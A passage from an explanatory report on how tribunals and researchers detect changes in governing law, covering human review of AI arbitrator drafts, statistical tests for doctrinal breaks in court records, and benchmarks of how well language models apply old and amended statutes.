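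Late labels can also make a change look smaller than it is. If half the labels that arrive in a month follow the old rule and half follow the new one, the error rate among them is 18%, not 26%. The tribunal can avoid this by grouping labels by the version of the law the auditor applied rather than by the month they arrived.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which provides private dispute resolution, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that two parties argue entirely on paper. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 annotated construction awards, and both parties have to opt in. Under the AAA's rules, the AI makes a preliminary decision, which a human arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises.

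According to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties first check the system's summaries of their submissions. The arbitrator then edits the system's summary of the key issues and comments on its analysis of them. The system drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the draft. The arbitrator's changes are therefore overrides, and the arbitrator's agreement with the draft is weak evidence that it was right, because they read the system's reasoning before deciding.

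As of March 2026, there was no award to learn from, partly because both sides must agree to use the system, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). Even with many awards, appeals would yield few labels. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government in *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning. The federal statute lets them set an award aside on narrow grounds such as misconduct or bias. Several sets of AAA rules allow clerical and computational errors to be corrected after an award but do not reopen the merits, according to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*. An award based on overruled law could therefore stand without any court record of the mistake.

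The AAA can get independent outcomes from cases where parties decline the AI process and an arbitrator decides in the traditional way. It could run the system on the same files afterwards and compare the results. But parties who decline may have different disputes from those who accept, so this comparison would have the selective labels problem too.

Legislators and courts have so far focused on who makes the decision. From January 2027, a California statute will bar arbitrators from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI, and a Quebec court has annulled an award for such delegation (Mayer Brown, *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use*, 2026). A ban on delegation makes the arbitrator responsible for the result, but it would produce an independent label only if the arbitrator also reached a view before reading the AI's output.

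### Warnings to judges in China

Some Chinese courts use software that issues a warning when a judge's draft judgment departs from earlier similar cases. The Diplomat (2019) described early attempts at this. In 2022, the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*, issued by China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, called on courts to support such warnings. The Opinions list them under judicial management, in the same article as the detection of irregular conduct and corruption risks. The Opinions also forbid AI from replacing the judge and allow users to decline its help.

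In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) uses fieldwork and official documents to describe how the warnings work. Judges must justify a deviation to the court's leadership before they can proceed, and some platforms automatically propose a correction. Luo argues that this creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

Suppose the deposit tribunal used such a system, with judges deciding every claim. Before the ruling on late lists, about 20 late-list judgments a month would depart from the usual result and trigger warnings. Afterwards, judges who applied the new law would trigger 180 warnings. Counting the warnings across the tribunal would reveal the ruling within days. If each warning were handled separately, judges would have to explain 180 judgments that followed the law.

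The pressure to conform could also remove the evidence that the law has changed. If judges conformed in 160 of those 180 claims, only 20 deviations would remain, as many as before the ruling. The 160 wrong judgments would then enter the database as similar cases for later judges, much as a model's own decisions can become its training data. Luo does not report how often judges conform, so the size of this effect in China is unknown.

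Courts can reduce the problem by changing what the software compares rulings against. The warnings Luo describes can be based on administrative guidelines as well as past rulings, so court leaders could announce a new rule and update the guidelines at once. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) explain that Chinese courts aim above all for consistency across the system and draw on a curated set of judgments that may leave out controversial ones. They add that judges still have to apply the law to the facts of each case, but have limited means and incentives to question the system. A centrally announced change may therefore reach the software quickly, while a change that begins with a few judges reading a statute differently would look like a series of errors.

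### How auditors should decide

Auditors can reproduce the same problem if they are told to check whether the model follows past decisions. They need to decide each claim under the governing law, including any ruling issued since the model was trained, and the tribunal should not count their disagreement with the model as their mistake. If half the auditors have not heard about the ruling on late lists and still apply the old rule, the measured error rate rises to 18% instead of 26%, and the CUSUM test needs about 310 labels, or six months of audits, instead of 89.

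Auditors should also record their decision before they see the model's. Suppose that seeing its answer first leads them to accept it in half the claims where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured error rate then rises from 5% before the ruling to 13% after it, both underestimates, and detecting the change takes about 190 labels, or nearly four months.

Having two auditors decide some of the same claims separately would help. If they start to disagree as the model's error rate rises, one of them may not know about the ruling, or the new rule may be too vague for either to apply with confidence.

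## Statistical tests for doctrinal change in case records

Counting the model's errors can miss a change in the law that leaves the error rate the same, as the 14-day limit on late lists did. A more direct approach is to test, without using the model, whether courts now treat the same facts differently. Researchers have tried this on the records of human courts since at least 1995, usually with small samples and years of hindsight.

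### A decision tree that keeps changing

In *Detecting Change in Legal Concepts* (1995), Edwina Rissland and Timur Friedman looked for drift in the meaning of "good faith" in American bankruptcy law. Under Chapter 13 of the bankruptcy code, a person with a regular income can propose to repay part of their debts over several years. The court approves the plan only if the person proposed it in good faith, a phrase the statute does not define. Rissland and Friedman coded 55 decisions from 1980 to 1990 by 61 features.

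Their program represented the rule as a decision tree, which predicts an outcome through a series of questions. On the deposit docket, the first question, at the root, might be whether the landlord sent the list late, and the next whether he acted in good faith. As new cases arrived, the program compared each tree with the one before and counted the structural changes, giving more weight to those near the root. It then smoothed these scores with a running average and tested them for a trend with Kendall's test. As a program learns a stable rule, each new case should change the tree less than the last, so a rising score suggests that the rule is changing.

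Suppose a change at the root counts 1, a change at the second level 0.5 and a change at the third 0.25, and seven new claims score 0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 1 and 0.75. The running averages of three scores are 0.17, 0.25, 0.33, 0.58 and 0.67. Kendall's test counts the pairs of averages in which the later average is higher and subtracts the pairs in which it is lower. All ten pairs rise, so the result is 10, the highest possible. If every order of the five values were equally likely, this result would occur once in 120 times.

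But running averages overlap, so their orders are not equally likely. An average is higher than the previous one whenever the newest score is higher than the score that dropped out. With seven independent scores and no ties, the probability that all five averages are in rising order is 1 in 24. Smoothing therefore makes this false trend five times as likely as it would be if all orders were equally likely, as in the standard test.

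With a window of 12 cases, most settings of Rissland and Friedman's program signalled drift by about case 18. Case 17 was *Estus*, a 1982 decision in which a federal appeals court listed eleven factors for judging good faith. By case 18 the program had seen at most one decision after *Estus*, which is very little to learn a new standard from. The signal may instead mean that courts were already moving toward that standard, or that the program's decision tree had not yet settled. In a branch with five cases and mixed outcomes, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 61 features will separate the outcomes perfectly, even if the value of every feature is set by a coin toss. One more case can easily change which feature the tree uses at that branch.

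The program also tried a replacement tree but rejected it because it predicted no better than the old one. The rejection is weak evidence against a change in the law, because a tree grown from cases 7 to 18, for example, would have learned from ten decisions before *Estus*.

The structure of a tree is also an indirect measure of the rule. Most tree-growing methods start at the root with the question that best separates the outcomes across all cases. If a new campus led to many more claims about shared flats, a question about flats could move up the tree even though the law had not changed. The ruling on late lists, however, could leave every question in place and change only the answer at the end of one branch, from landlord to tenant. A score that counted changed questions but not changed answers would not detect that change.

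### Testing for a break on a known date

There is a simpler method for a suspected change with a known date. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed fitting one regression to all the data and then separate regressions to the data before and after the date. The test is whether the separate regressions fit better than chance would explain. For yes-or-no outcomes, the measure of fit is the likelihood L, the probability that the fitted model gives to the outcomes that occurred, and the test statistic is

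LR = 2 × (ln L_before + ln L_after − ln L_all)

If nothing changed, LR roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coefficient that the test allows to differ.

Suppose auditors decide 20 late-list claims, ten from before the ruling and ten from after it. Tenants win one of the earlier claims and nine of the later ones. A single model for all 20 claims gives tenants a 50% chance of winning, so ln L_all is 20 × ln(0.5) = −13.9. Separate models give them a 10% chance before the ruling and a 90% chance after it, so each period contributes ln(0.1) + 9 × ln(0.9) = −3.25. LR is 14.7, above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level. By this approximation, chance alone would produce such a result about once in 8,000 times.

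### Votes before and after *Lemon*

Political scientists took up the Chow test in an argument over whether precedent influences the US Supreme Court. In 1999 Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal reported that justices who had dissented in a landmark case followed the precedent in only 12% of later related cases. Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer replied in 2002 that this study had looked for the wrong kind of influence. They argued that a major precedent creates a "jurisprudential regime", which settles which facts the justices consider and how much weight each fact gets, but does not dictate the result. A new regime should therefore change the coefficients of a regression. They found such a change in free-expression cases after two 1972 decisions made it central whether a law restricts speech because of its content.

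Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, applied the same idea to the Establishment Clause, which bars government from establishing a religion. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Court held that a law satisfies the clause only if it has a secular purpose, its main effect neither advances nor inhibits religion, and it does not entangle government excessively with religion. Their regression covered 743 votes by individual justices between 1947 and 2000, 123 before *Lemon* and 620 after. They coded a vote as 1 if it accommodated religion and 0 if it favoured separation of church and state.

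The Chow statistic was 35.3 with six degrees of freedom, far above the 5% threshold of 12.6. The coefficients are easier to read as probabilities, so each figure below is the chance of an accommodating vote in a case that would be evenly balanced without the named feature.

| Feature of the law | Before *Lemon* | After *Lemon* | Is the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires government monitoring | 92% | 31% | Yes |
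| Has support in historical practice | 98% | 59% | Yes |
| Concerns a general government service, such as school transport | 92% | 44% | Yes |
| Treats religions neutrally | 65% | 72% | No |
| Lacks a secular purpose | 46% | 37% | No |

The reversal on monitoring fits the rule against entanglement. The evidence on the other two parts of the test is weaker. Secular purpose and neutrality had significant effects only after *Lemon*, but the changes in their coefficients were too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the evidence for a break therefore comes from monitoring and from two considerations that lost their influence.

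The figures from before *Lemon* also rest on few legal issues. With nine justices voting on each, 123 votes cover about 14 issues, and the regression had to use these to estimate the effects of five features of the law as well as the justices' attitudes. The paper marks the effect of attitudes before *Lemon* as significant but prints a coefficient of −0.440 with a standard error of 0.688, so at least one of the significance marker, the coefficient and the standard error must be wrong.

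New justices could produce the same pattern as new law, so Kritzer and Richards repeated the analysis with only the seven justices who decided cases in both periods. The Chow statistic barely fell, to 32.0, although only 242 votes remained. Turnover on the Court can have large effects. *The Roberts Court and the Transformation of Constitutional Protections for Religion* reports that religious organisations have won over 83% of their cases under Chief Justice Roberts, compared with about 50% in earlier eras since 1953, and attributes the increase largely to new justices.

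New justices can change the law as well as the results. In 2022, in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District*, the Court said it had long ago abandoned *Lemon*, and it told judges to look to historical practice instead. It did not say when it had abandoned *Lemon*, and a Chow test needs a date. The 2003 study quotes a 1993 opinion in which Justice Scalia compared *Lemon* to a ghoul that keeps rising from its grave. Scalia also noted that at least five sitting justices had attacked *Lemon* in their own opinions.

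### Nine votes on the same case

In *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making* (2010), Jeffrey Lax and Kelly Rader objected that the standard test treats every vote as an independent observation, even though votes cluster by case and by term. The nine justices who vote on a case have read the same briefs, and a feature of the case that the regression omits can push all of them the same way.

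Suppose tenants win 4 of 10 late-list claims before some date and 6 of 10 after it. LR is 0.8, which is far from significant. Now suppose nine judges decide each claim and are always unanimous. Counting votes instead of outcomes increases the sample from 20 to 180 and multiplies LR by nine, to 7.2. This would appear significant at the 1% level, although the extra votes add no information.

Lax and Rader proposed a randomisation test instead. Such a test randomly assigns whole cases, or whole terms, to a pretend "before" and "after", recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that produce a statistic at least as large as the real one. In the example with nine judges, about two thirds of the splits would do so, so the apparent break is not statistically significant. When Lax and Rader applied their test to the supposed regimes, they found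 little evidence that precedents affected the justices' votes.

A rough calculation shows that the *Lemon* result may not be statistically significant if votes in the same case are correlated. A common correction divides the statistic by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per case and ρ is the correlation between them that the regression does not explain. With nine votes per case, the *Lemon* statistic of 35.3 falls below the threshold of 12.6 once ρ exceeds about 0.23. That much correlation is quite plausible when the regression describes each law by a handful of yes-or-no features.

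Kritzer and Richards (2010), in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, answered that the Chow test was only one part of their method. They had also compared their chosen dates with other possible dates and required the changes in the coefficients to make sense in light of the decision. In two other areas of law, they had obtained significant results but discarded them because the pattern did not fit the legal change. When they repeated their tests allowing for clustering, some but not all of their original results held.

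The two discarded results show that Kritzer and Richards did not accept every statistically significant break, but also that the test can find breaks where its users see no corresponding change in doctrine. The method therefore depends on judgment about which patterns make sense, and researchers can more easily find a sensible reading of a pattern after they have seen it.

### Estimating the date from the record

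The threshold of 3.84 applies to a single date chosen in advance. Someone who tests many dates and keeps the one with the largest test statistic will exceed that threshold by chance more often. The econometrician Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 that, for one coefficient and a search over the middle 70% of the record, the threshold should be nearly 9.

Pang, Friedman and colleagues (2012), in *Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes*, went further and estimated both the number of breaks and their dates. They used a probit regression, in which the probability of a given vote is Φ(xβ), where x is the list of case features, β their coefficients and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Their supplementary material explains the estimation.

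1. Each regime has its own coefficients, and the record begins in the first regime.
2. At each step in the record, the current regime either continues or gives way to the next. The model estimates the probability of each.
3. A simulation alternates between drawing coefficients for each regime and drawing the regime to which each observation belongs. After many rounds, the draws show which dates are plausible for a break.
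4. The researchers repeat this for models with different numbers of breaks and compare the models by their marginal likelihood.

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the observed outcomes averaged over the prior distribution of the model's coefficients. It penalises needless breaks because a model with more coefficients spreads its probability over more possible outcomes. In the earlier example of 20 late-list claims, assume that every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely in advance. If tenants win 1 of the first 10 claims and 9 of the next 10, the marginal likelihood favours a break by 321 to 1. If they win 4 and then 6, it favours no break by 1.4 to 1, even though separate win rates always fit the data at least as well as a single rate.

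Step 3 depends on a calculation that runs forward through the record. Suppose tenants win 10% of late-list claims in the first regime and 90% in the second, and the chance of a switch is 1% per claim. If the first regime is known to have applied until now, one tenant win raises the probability of the second to 8%. The next three wins in a row raise it to 48%, 89% and 99%. The full method then works backwards from the end of the record, so later cases help to date the break.

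A regime in this model can never return once it has ended. If a court restored an overruled test, as the American labour board did with its joint-employer test, the model would treat the restored test as a third regime and estimate its coefficients from scratch.

Pang and colleagues reported findings consistent with regimes in Establishment Clause and administrative law cases. Their method therefore gave the *Lemon* regime relatively good support without assuming its date. They found little support for regimes in search and seizure cases or in free speech cases, where Richards and Kritzer first reported one.

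Even in administrative law, a break in how judges weigh facts may not alter who wins. The best-known candidate for a regime there is *Chevron* (1984), which required courts to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. *Deference Realities* (2026), which compares periods going back to 1875, still leaves open the possibility that deference law does not affect the outcomes of agency litigation. If so, a tribunal might hardly need to change its model after a famous overruling.

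### When the law moves gradually

All of these tests look for a sudden break, but the law may not change that way. In *The Nature of Legal Change on the U.S. Supreme Court*, Bartels and O'Geen (2015) considered two alternatives to the theory of regimes, one in which the effect of a legal category evolves over time and one in which it stays the same. They compared legal categories with one another within each period, and they also compared the periods.

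The gap in success rates between two categories of case can stay the same while the rates themselves change. Suppose tenants win 10% of late-list claims and 5% of claims with a punctual list, and ten years later they win 30% and 25%. The gap is still five points, which suggests that lateness matters as much as before. But tenants do far better in both categories, which suggests that something has changed. Using free-expression cases from a longer period than earlier studies, Bartels and O'Geen found results consistent with a sudden break, with gradual change and with stability. They also argue that precedent can matter under any of the three, so a Chow test that finds no break does not show that the law had no influence.

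A gradual change can also look like a sudden one. If tenants' share of late-list wins rose by two points every year for 20 years, a Chow test at the midpoint would compare two decades whose averages differ by 20 points. With enough cases, the test would indicate a break, although nothing unusual happened that year.

### Cases that a court chooses for itself

The Supreme Court chooses nearly all its cases, which adds a further stage of selection after the parties decide not to settle. Kastellec and Lax (2008), in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics*, used simulations to measure how much this could distort estimates of the weight of each fact. They started with a random sample of published appeals court decisions on police searches from 1960 to 1990 and copied it ten times to make a pool of 12,610 cases. They then assigned a "true" weight to each fact, such as whether the police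 searched a home or had a warrant, and drew an outcome for each case from these weights.

Each simulated docket had 300 cases, about 180 chosen at random and the other 120 chosen by a strategy that the Court might use. Kastellec and Lax ran each strategy 1,000 times and estimated the weights as a researcher would, from the chosen cases alone. Under the true weights, the Court was about 40 percentage points less likely to uphold a search if it took place in a home. If the Court favoured close cases with liberal outcomes, the typical estimate was a drop of 49 points. If it favoured anomalous cases, whose facts pointed strongly one way but whose outcome went the other, the typical estimate was a rise of 3.5 points. For searches that accompanied an arrest, selecting anomalous cases led the researcher to reject the true weight in every simulation.

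The strategies with the smallest standard errors gave the least accurate estimates of a warrant's effect.

How far this undermines the research on regimes depends on how the Court chooses its cases. Choosing anomalous cases selects on outcome, which directly distorts P(Y|X), while choosing close cases selects only on facts and caused much less error. Weights estimated from close cases misclassified about 18% of the remaining cases, compared with 19% for a random sample and 30% for anomalous cases. The Court probably uses a mixture of strategies that nobody can observe in full.

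A constant bias might do limited harm to a comparison over time. But Kastellec and Lax point out that a new regime would be expected to change which cases the Court selects, and litigants may also change which decisions they appeal. A difference in weights before and after a landmark decision could then come from changes in case selection, in the law, or in both.

Suppose a higher court hears 40 late-list claims a year from the deposit docket and always upholds the tribunal. One year it picks claims at random, and 4 of the 40 are tenant wins. The next year it looks for unusual results and picks 20 tenant wins and 20 landlord wins. The Chow statistic is 16.3, which is highly significant, even though the law has not changed.

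### From old records to a live docket

A tribunal that decides 1,000 deposit claims a month can detect a change in the law much more easily than a researcher with 14 legal issues from before *Lemon*, because it sees the same fact pattern repeatedly. After the ruling, a month's audit should find about nine tenant wins in ten late-list claims, a result with a chance of less than 1 in 100 million under the old rule. If someone already suspects that a particular ruling changed a particular kind of claim, comparing outcomes before and after the ruling will show within weeks whether it did, without any assumption about the model's errors.

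A monitor built on published appeals would be affected by whatever made the higher court take those cases. A random audit avoids this selection problem, but neither method would show which disputes the parties had settled.

The clustering objection still applies. If one landlord owns hundreds of flats and sends every list late for the same reason, eight audited claims against him are closer to one observation than to eight. The same goes for claims decided by one auditor who misunderstands the ruling. A randomisation test can handle this by shuffling each landlord's or each auditor's claims as a block. With only a few auditors, though, there may be too few blocks to shuffle, so the tribunal should spread late-list claims among them from the start.

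Continuous monitoring needs more care because the threshold for a Chow test, unlike those for sequential error-rate tests, does not allow for repeating the test every month. The forward part of the change-point calculation can run as labels arrive, but the backward part needs later cases to refine the estimated date of the change. This delay hardly matters for an overruling, because the date of the judgment is known, but with a gradual reinterpretation the tribunal may not know for months which of its past decisions are doubtful.

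The most useful idea in the *Lemon* study may be its requirement that a change fit the ruling that supposedly caused it. If the ruling on late lists caused an alarm, the weight of lateness should change sharply, the landlord's good faith should stop mattering, and the weight of missing photographs should stay about the same. If all the weights move together, a new group of auditors or a redesigned form is a more likely cause. To keep this check unbiased, the tribunal should write down the expected pattern when the ruling comes out, before anyone looks at the new outcomes.

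## Giving the model the governing law as an input

The tests so far look for a change in outcomes that the facts of the claims cannot explain. The ruling on late lists explains that change, and the tribunal could give the model the ruling along with each claim. This makes sense mainly for a large language model (LLM), which can read a legal text and, at least in principle, apply it to a description of the facts.

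### The law as part of the input

Let L be the version of the law that governs a claim. The link between facts and outcomes at time t is then an average over versions:

P_t(Y|X) = Σ_L P(Y|X,L) P_t(L)

P_t(L) is the share of claims at time t that version L of the law governs. If that share depends on the facts X, such as the date of the tenancy, P_t(L|X) replaces P_t(L).

On the deposit docket, the old law governs every late-list claim before the ruling and none after it, so the share that tenants should win rises from 10% to 90%. If the new law governed only a quarter of the claims, tenants would win 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. If a model were given only the facts, the claims would appear to fall under one vague rule, even though each falls under one of two fairly clear rules.

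P(Y|X,L) has not changed for either version of the law. Only P_t(L) has changed, and L is now part of the input, so what looked like concept drift is now covariate shift. The proof that input monitors miss a change in the rule no longer applies, because the inputs now change too. Every claim after the ruling includes a legal text that no earlier claim had, so even the simplest input check would detect the change.

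That alarm is of little use, because it goes off only when someone who already knows about the ruling adds it to the system. How a tribunal notices a new authority is a separate problem. The alarm would also flag all 1,000 claims a month, although the ruling affects only 200. The main benefit of the input is that the model could change its answers on the day of the ruling, while an audit of 50 claims a month needs nearly two months just to detect the change.

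For this to work, the tribunal has to supply the right version of the law for each claim, and the model has to apply it. The model cannot learn to do this from the docket's past decisions, because the same law governed all of them. A classifier that ignored L would fit those decisions as well as one that used it. The tribunal would therefore be relying on whatever the LLM learned elsewhere about applying a text to facts.

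### Old and new law in force together

The ruling on late lists applies to every pending claim, but statutes often do not. Suppose the legislature had made the same change by amendment, but only for tenancies signed on or after 1 January. The old law would still govern claims from older tenancies, which would keep arriving for years. The table shows how many of the 200 late-list claims a month the model would get wrong if it followed whatever text it received.

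| Claims under the new law | Errors with the old text for all | Errors with the current text for all | Errors with the right version for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 200 | 28 | 172 | 20 |
| 100 of 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 190 of 200 | 172 | 28 | 20 |

In the first months after the amendment, a model that was given the current text and followed it would do far worse than a model with no information about the amendment.

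*NitiBench+* gives a real example from Thailand. An insured woman died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the section in force did not include siblings among the heirs who could receive the money. A 2015 amendment added them. A model agreed with the Court when given the old text, but awarded the money to the sister when given the current text.

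This can affect a large part of a court's work. The audit behind *NitiBench+* found that 67% of the Thai Supreme Court's decisions cite law that has since changed, compared with 43% in the administrative courts and 23% in the specialised appeal court. High scores on other legal benchmarks are weak evidence that a model can handle this problem. Of 53 benchmarks the paper examined, nine recorded which version of a statute the answer relied on, and none graded a model on it.

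Storing every version of the law with its dates is easier than deciding which date counts. It might be the date of the tenancy agreement, the deadline for the list, the filing of the claim or the hearing. *NitiBench+* uses the date of the decision, and its search tool filters out any text not in force on that day, so the model never has to choose between versions. This design is sensible for most cases, but some of the benchmark's decisions rest on statutes that the legislature had already repealed when the court ruled, and a filter on the decision date alone would exclude that governing law. For the deposit docket, the claim form would need a field for the date the tenancy began.

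Sometimes nobody knows yet which version of a law governs. In 2018, India amended its Specific Relief Act to require courts, with some exceptions, to order a party to perform a contract, which had previously been discretionary. In 2022, the Supreme Court held in *Katta Sujatha Reddy v. Siddamsetty Infra Projects* that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts. The court recalled that judgment in late 2024, and *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) treats the question as still open.

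If the tribunal thought it 60% likely that a new rule applied to a particular late-list claim, the formula would give the tenant a 58% chance of winning. That figure includes uncertainty about whether the new rule applies, which a reader could mistake for uncertainty about the facts. Running the model once under each version of the law would show whether the predicted outcome depends on that legal question, which a judge could then decide.

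### Leaving the choice of version to the model

*CALRK-Bench* (Jung, Yoon and Cho, 2026) used 100 questions on Korean law to test whether models can work out from the dates which version of the law applies. Each question summarises a real judgment, describes a later change in the law, and asks which dates for the act and the trial would still lead a court to a similar result. The changes were amendments, reversals of precedent, and constitutional rulings that struck down a statute. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

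| Model | Correct when the old law governs | Correct when the new law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5% | 60% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 49% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 20% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 72% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 62% |

Scores of 0% and 5% on the old-law questions are far below chance, so these models must have systematically chosen wrong options, most likely those under which the new law would apply. More reasoning before the answer helped a great deal, although GPT-5 reached 50% on these questions at medium effort and did no better at high effort. Newer models may well do better. But the questions described the change explicitly, and Jung and colleagues left out ambiguous and gradual changes, so choosing the right version of the law is harder in practice than in this test.

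The Indian audit gave the assistants no legal text. In the first quarter of 2026, John and colleagues put 60 short scenarios to ChatGPT, Meta AI and Perplexity's free service. Fifty scenarios tested settled contract law, and ten tested the 2018 amendment and related developments. ChatGPT ran GPT-5.2, and Perplexity ran Sonar, which searches the web before it answers. The researchers used Meta AI through WhatsApp, which did not show the underlying model.

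| Assistant | Correct, settled law | Correct, 2018 amendment | Errors with confidence of 9 or 10, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 of 50 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 7 errors |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 40 of 50 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 14 errors |
| Meta AI | 36 of 50 | 5 of 10 | 19 of 19 errors |

All three assistants did worse on the ten amendment cases, but with so few cases, none of the gaps is statistically significant by itself. Each assistant also missed only one more amendment case than it missed among the ten cases on damages and contract terms, so the amended law may not have been much harder than other difficult topics.

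Meta AI rated its confidence at 9 or 10 out of 10 in every answer it got wrong, which must include its five errors on the amendment. In one of the cases, it treated the question of earlier contracts as settled, with a confidence of 10. The instructions may have encouraged this confidence by telling each assistant to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict. Perplexity made errors despite having access to the web. In a case that depended on a mandatory 30-day notice, it invented a seven-day period.

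John and colleagues suspect that the many judgments from before the amendment outweigh the newer statute in the models' answers, but they acknowledge that testing the models from the outside cannot establish this. Either way, the remedy for a tribunal is to have its own staff or a date filter choose the text of the law given to the model.

The tribunal also has to include in L the rulings that interpret a statute, as well as the statute itself. The ruling on late lists did not change the text of the deposit statute, which lets a landlord make deductions if he sends the list by a deadline. A model that applied only the statute, and read it literally, would have decided every late-list claim for the tenant both before and after the ruling. It would have been wrong in 180 of 200 claims a month before the ruling and in 20 after it, without detecting any change.

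A model may fail to identify law that is missing from its input. Jung and colleagues tested this in another part of their benchmark by giving models only some of the provisions needed to answer a question and asking which further provision, if any, was necessary. GPT-5 chose correctly 72% of the time with minimal reasoning and 65% with slightly more. When nothing was missing, it was right 97% of the time at the higher setting. The questions concerned only statutes, so the results do not show how well a model would detect a missing precedent.

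### Swapping the text in Thai cases

*NitiBench+* provides the most direct measurement of how much the wrong version of the law worsens a model's answers. It gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) the facts of 1,670 decided cases, the date of each decision, and the sections that the court had relied on. One condition used the sections as they stood on the day of the decision, and the other used them as they stood on 1 September 2026. The models included Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B, Nemotron 3 Super and several adaptations for Thai. Each model answered three times.

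A panel of three LLMs graded the answers from 0 to 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale, which covers the verdict and the reasoning. An answer with the wrong verdict could get at most 4 points.

| Cases | Number | Points lost with the current text |
|---|---|---|
| Cited law unchanged | 487 | 0.01 |
| Cited law amended | 759 | 0.25 |
| – amendment changed the relevant rule | 428 | 0.45 |
| – amendment changed only the wording | 331 | 0.00 |
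| Cited law repealed | 424 | 0.79 |

The loss for repealed law measures something slightly different, because there is no current version and the model simply had no text for that section. The contrast between the two kinds of amendment is more informative. A new rule lowered the score and new wording did not, which is what one would expect of models that take in the meaning of a text and not just its surface. (The paper attributes the sorting of the amendments to manual labelling in one place and to "the judge" in another, so it is unclear how far people checked it.)

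The size of an amendment was a poor guide to its effect. *NitiBench+* measured size by breaking the old and new texts into all their three-character sequences and calculating the share of sequences that appear in only one of them. Changes of wording barely lowered scores even when they were large, while changes of rule lowered scores by 0.21 points when the edit was smaller than the median and 0.54 when it was larger. For example, changing "may" to "may not" in "A landlord who sends the list late may deduct the cost of damage" reverses the rule, but the measured size of the change is only about 0.10, the same as for a typical change of wording in the Thai statutes. A tribunal could not use a text comparison alone to decide which amendments matter.

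The effect on verdicts was small. On amended law, the models agreed with the court in 59.2% of answers when given the text in force at the time, and in 57.6% when given the current text. Even if the whole difference came from cases where the rule had changed, the gap in those cases would be only about three percentage points. Most of the drop in score came from answers that still reached the court's verdict but with weaker reasoning.

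This could mean that the changed rules seldom altered the result, or that the models often kept their initial verdict regardless of which text they were given. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it graded every answer against the court's decision and did not establish the right verdict under the current text. It therefore shows how much the wrong version reduced agreement with the court, but not whether the models changed their verdicts when they should have.

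The better models tended to lose more when given the wrong text. Muse Glimmer, which had the highest scores with the right text, lost 0.45 points on amended law and 1.35 on repealed law, while Pathumma, a small Thai model, lost nothing on amended law. Models that make little use of the text are less affected when it is wrong.

When the models had to find the law with a search tool, a date filter recovered only part of the loss, 0.11 points on amended law and 0.47 on repealed law. The models retrieved the right section 48% of the time with the filter and 40% without it. The weaker models hardly searched.

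More capable models have since been tested on the benchmark, but not with the version swap. On a leaderboard from November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.78 with a tool that searched the law in force and 7.40 from memory. The best of the 13 models in the experiment scored 5.75, even when given the right sections. A stronger model might lose more from the wrong text because it follows the text more closely, or it might lose less because it can recall the old law and detect that the text does not match the date.

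### Changing the rule on purpose

Real amendments can be hard to use for testing because courts may not have decided enough cases under the new text to supply correct answers. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *LawShift* by specifying how an answer should change instead of what it should be, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, someone testing a program that adds up bills can check that the total rises by £5 when they add a £5 item, even if they don't know the correct total.

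Han and colleagues split each provision into six parts: the person it covers, the act, the object of the act, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions (such as intent) and the punishment. They defined 31 types of revision, which widen or narrow a provision's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the punishment. For each type, they worked out whether and how the prediction should change. They tested five models, ranging from conventional neural networks to LLMs, on Chinese criminal law.

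The models were reliable when the outcome should stay the same but struggled when it should change. The LLMs adapted better only when the revision concerned sentencing. A model that ignored the law altogether would also be perfectly reliable when the outcome should stay the same, so the stable results are no evidence that a model uses the statute. The failures on the other revisions suggest that these models often did not use it properly.

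All five models did better when a revision stated the change explicitly than when it implied the same change in other words. On the deposit docket, an explicit revision would read "a landlord who sends the list late loses his deductions." An implicit one, "Deductions are available only where the list reached the tenant within the period," has the same effect without mentioning lateness or loss. Han and colleagues conclude that the models may rely on matching keywords. They also edited the facts in their tests, so a pass does not always show that the new law caused the new answer.

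*LawShift* dates from 2025, and LLMs have improved since. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark on the enforcement of environmental law, includes a task called "Legal Change Disturbance". Out of 100, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 77.6, GPT-5.5 76.9, Qwen3.7 Max 75.0, DeepSeek V4-Pro 71.2 and Qwen3.6-27B 69.9. All five scored much lower, at most 30, on spotting contradictions in the evidence.

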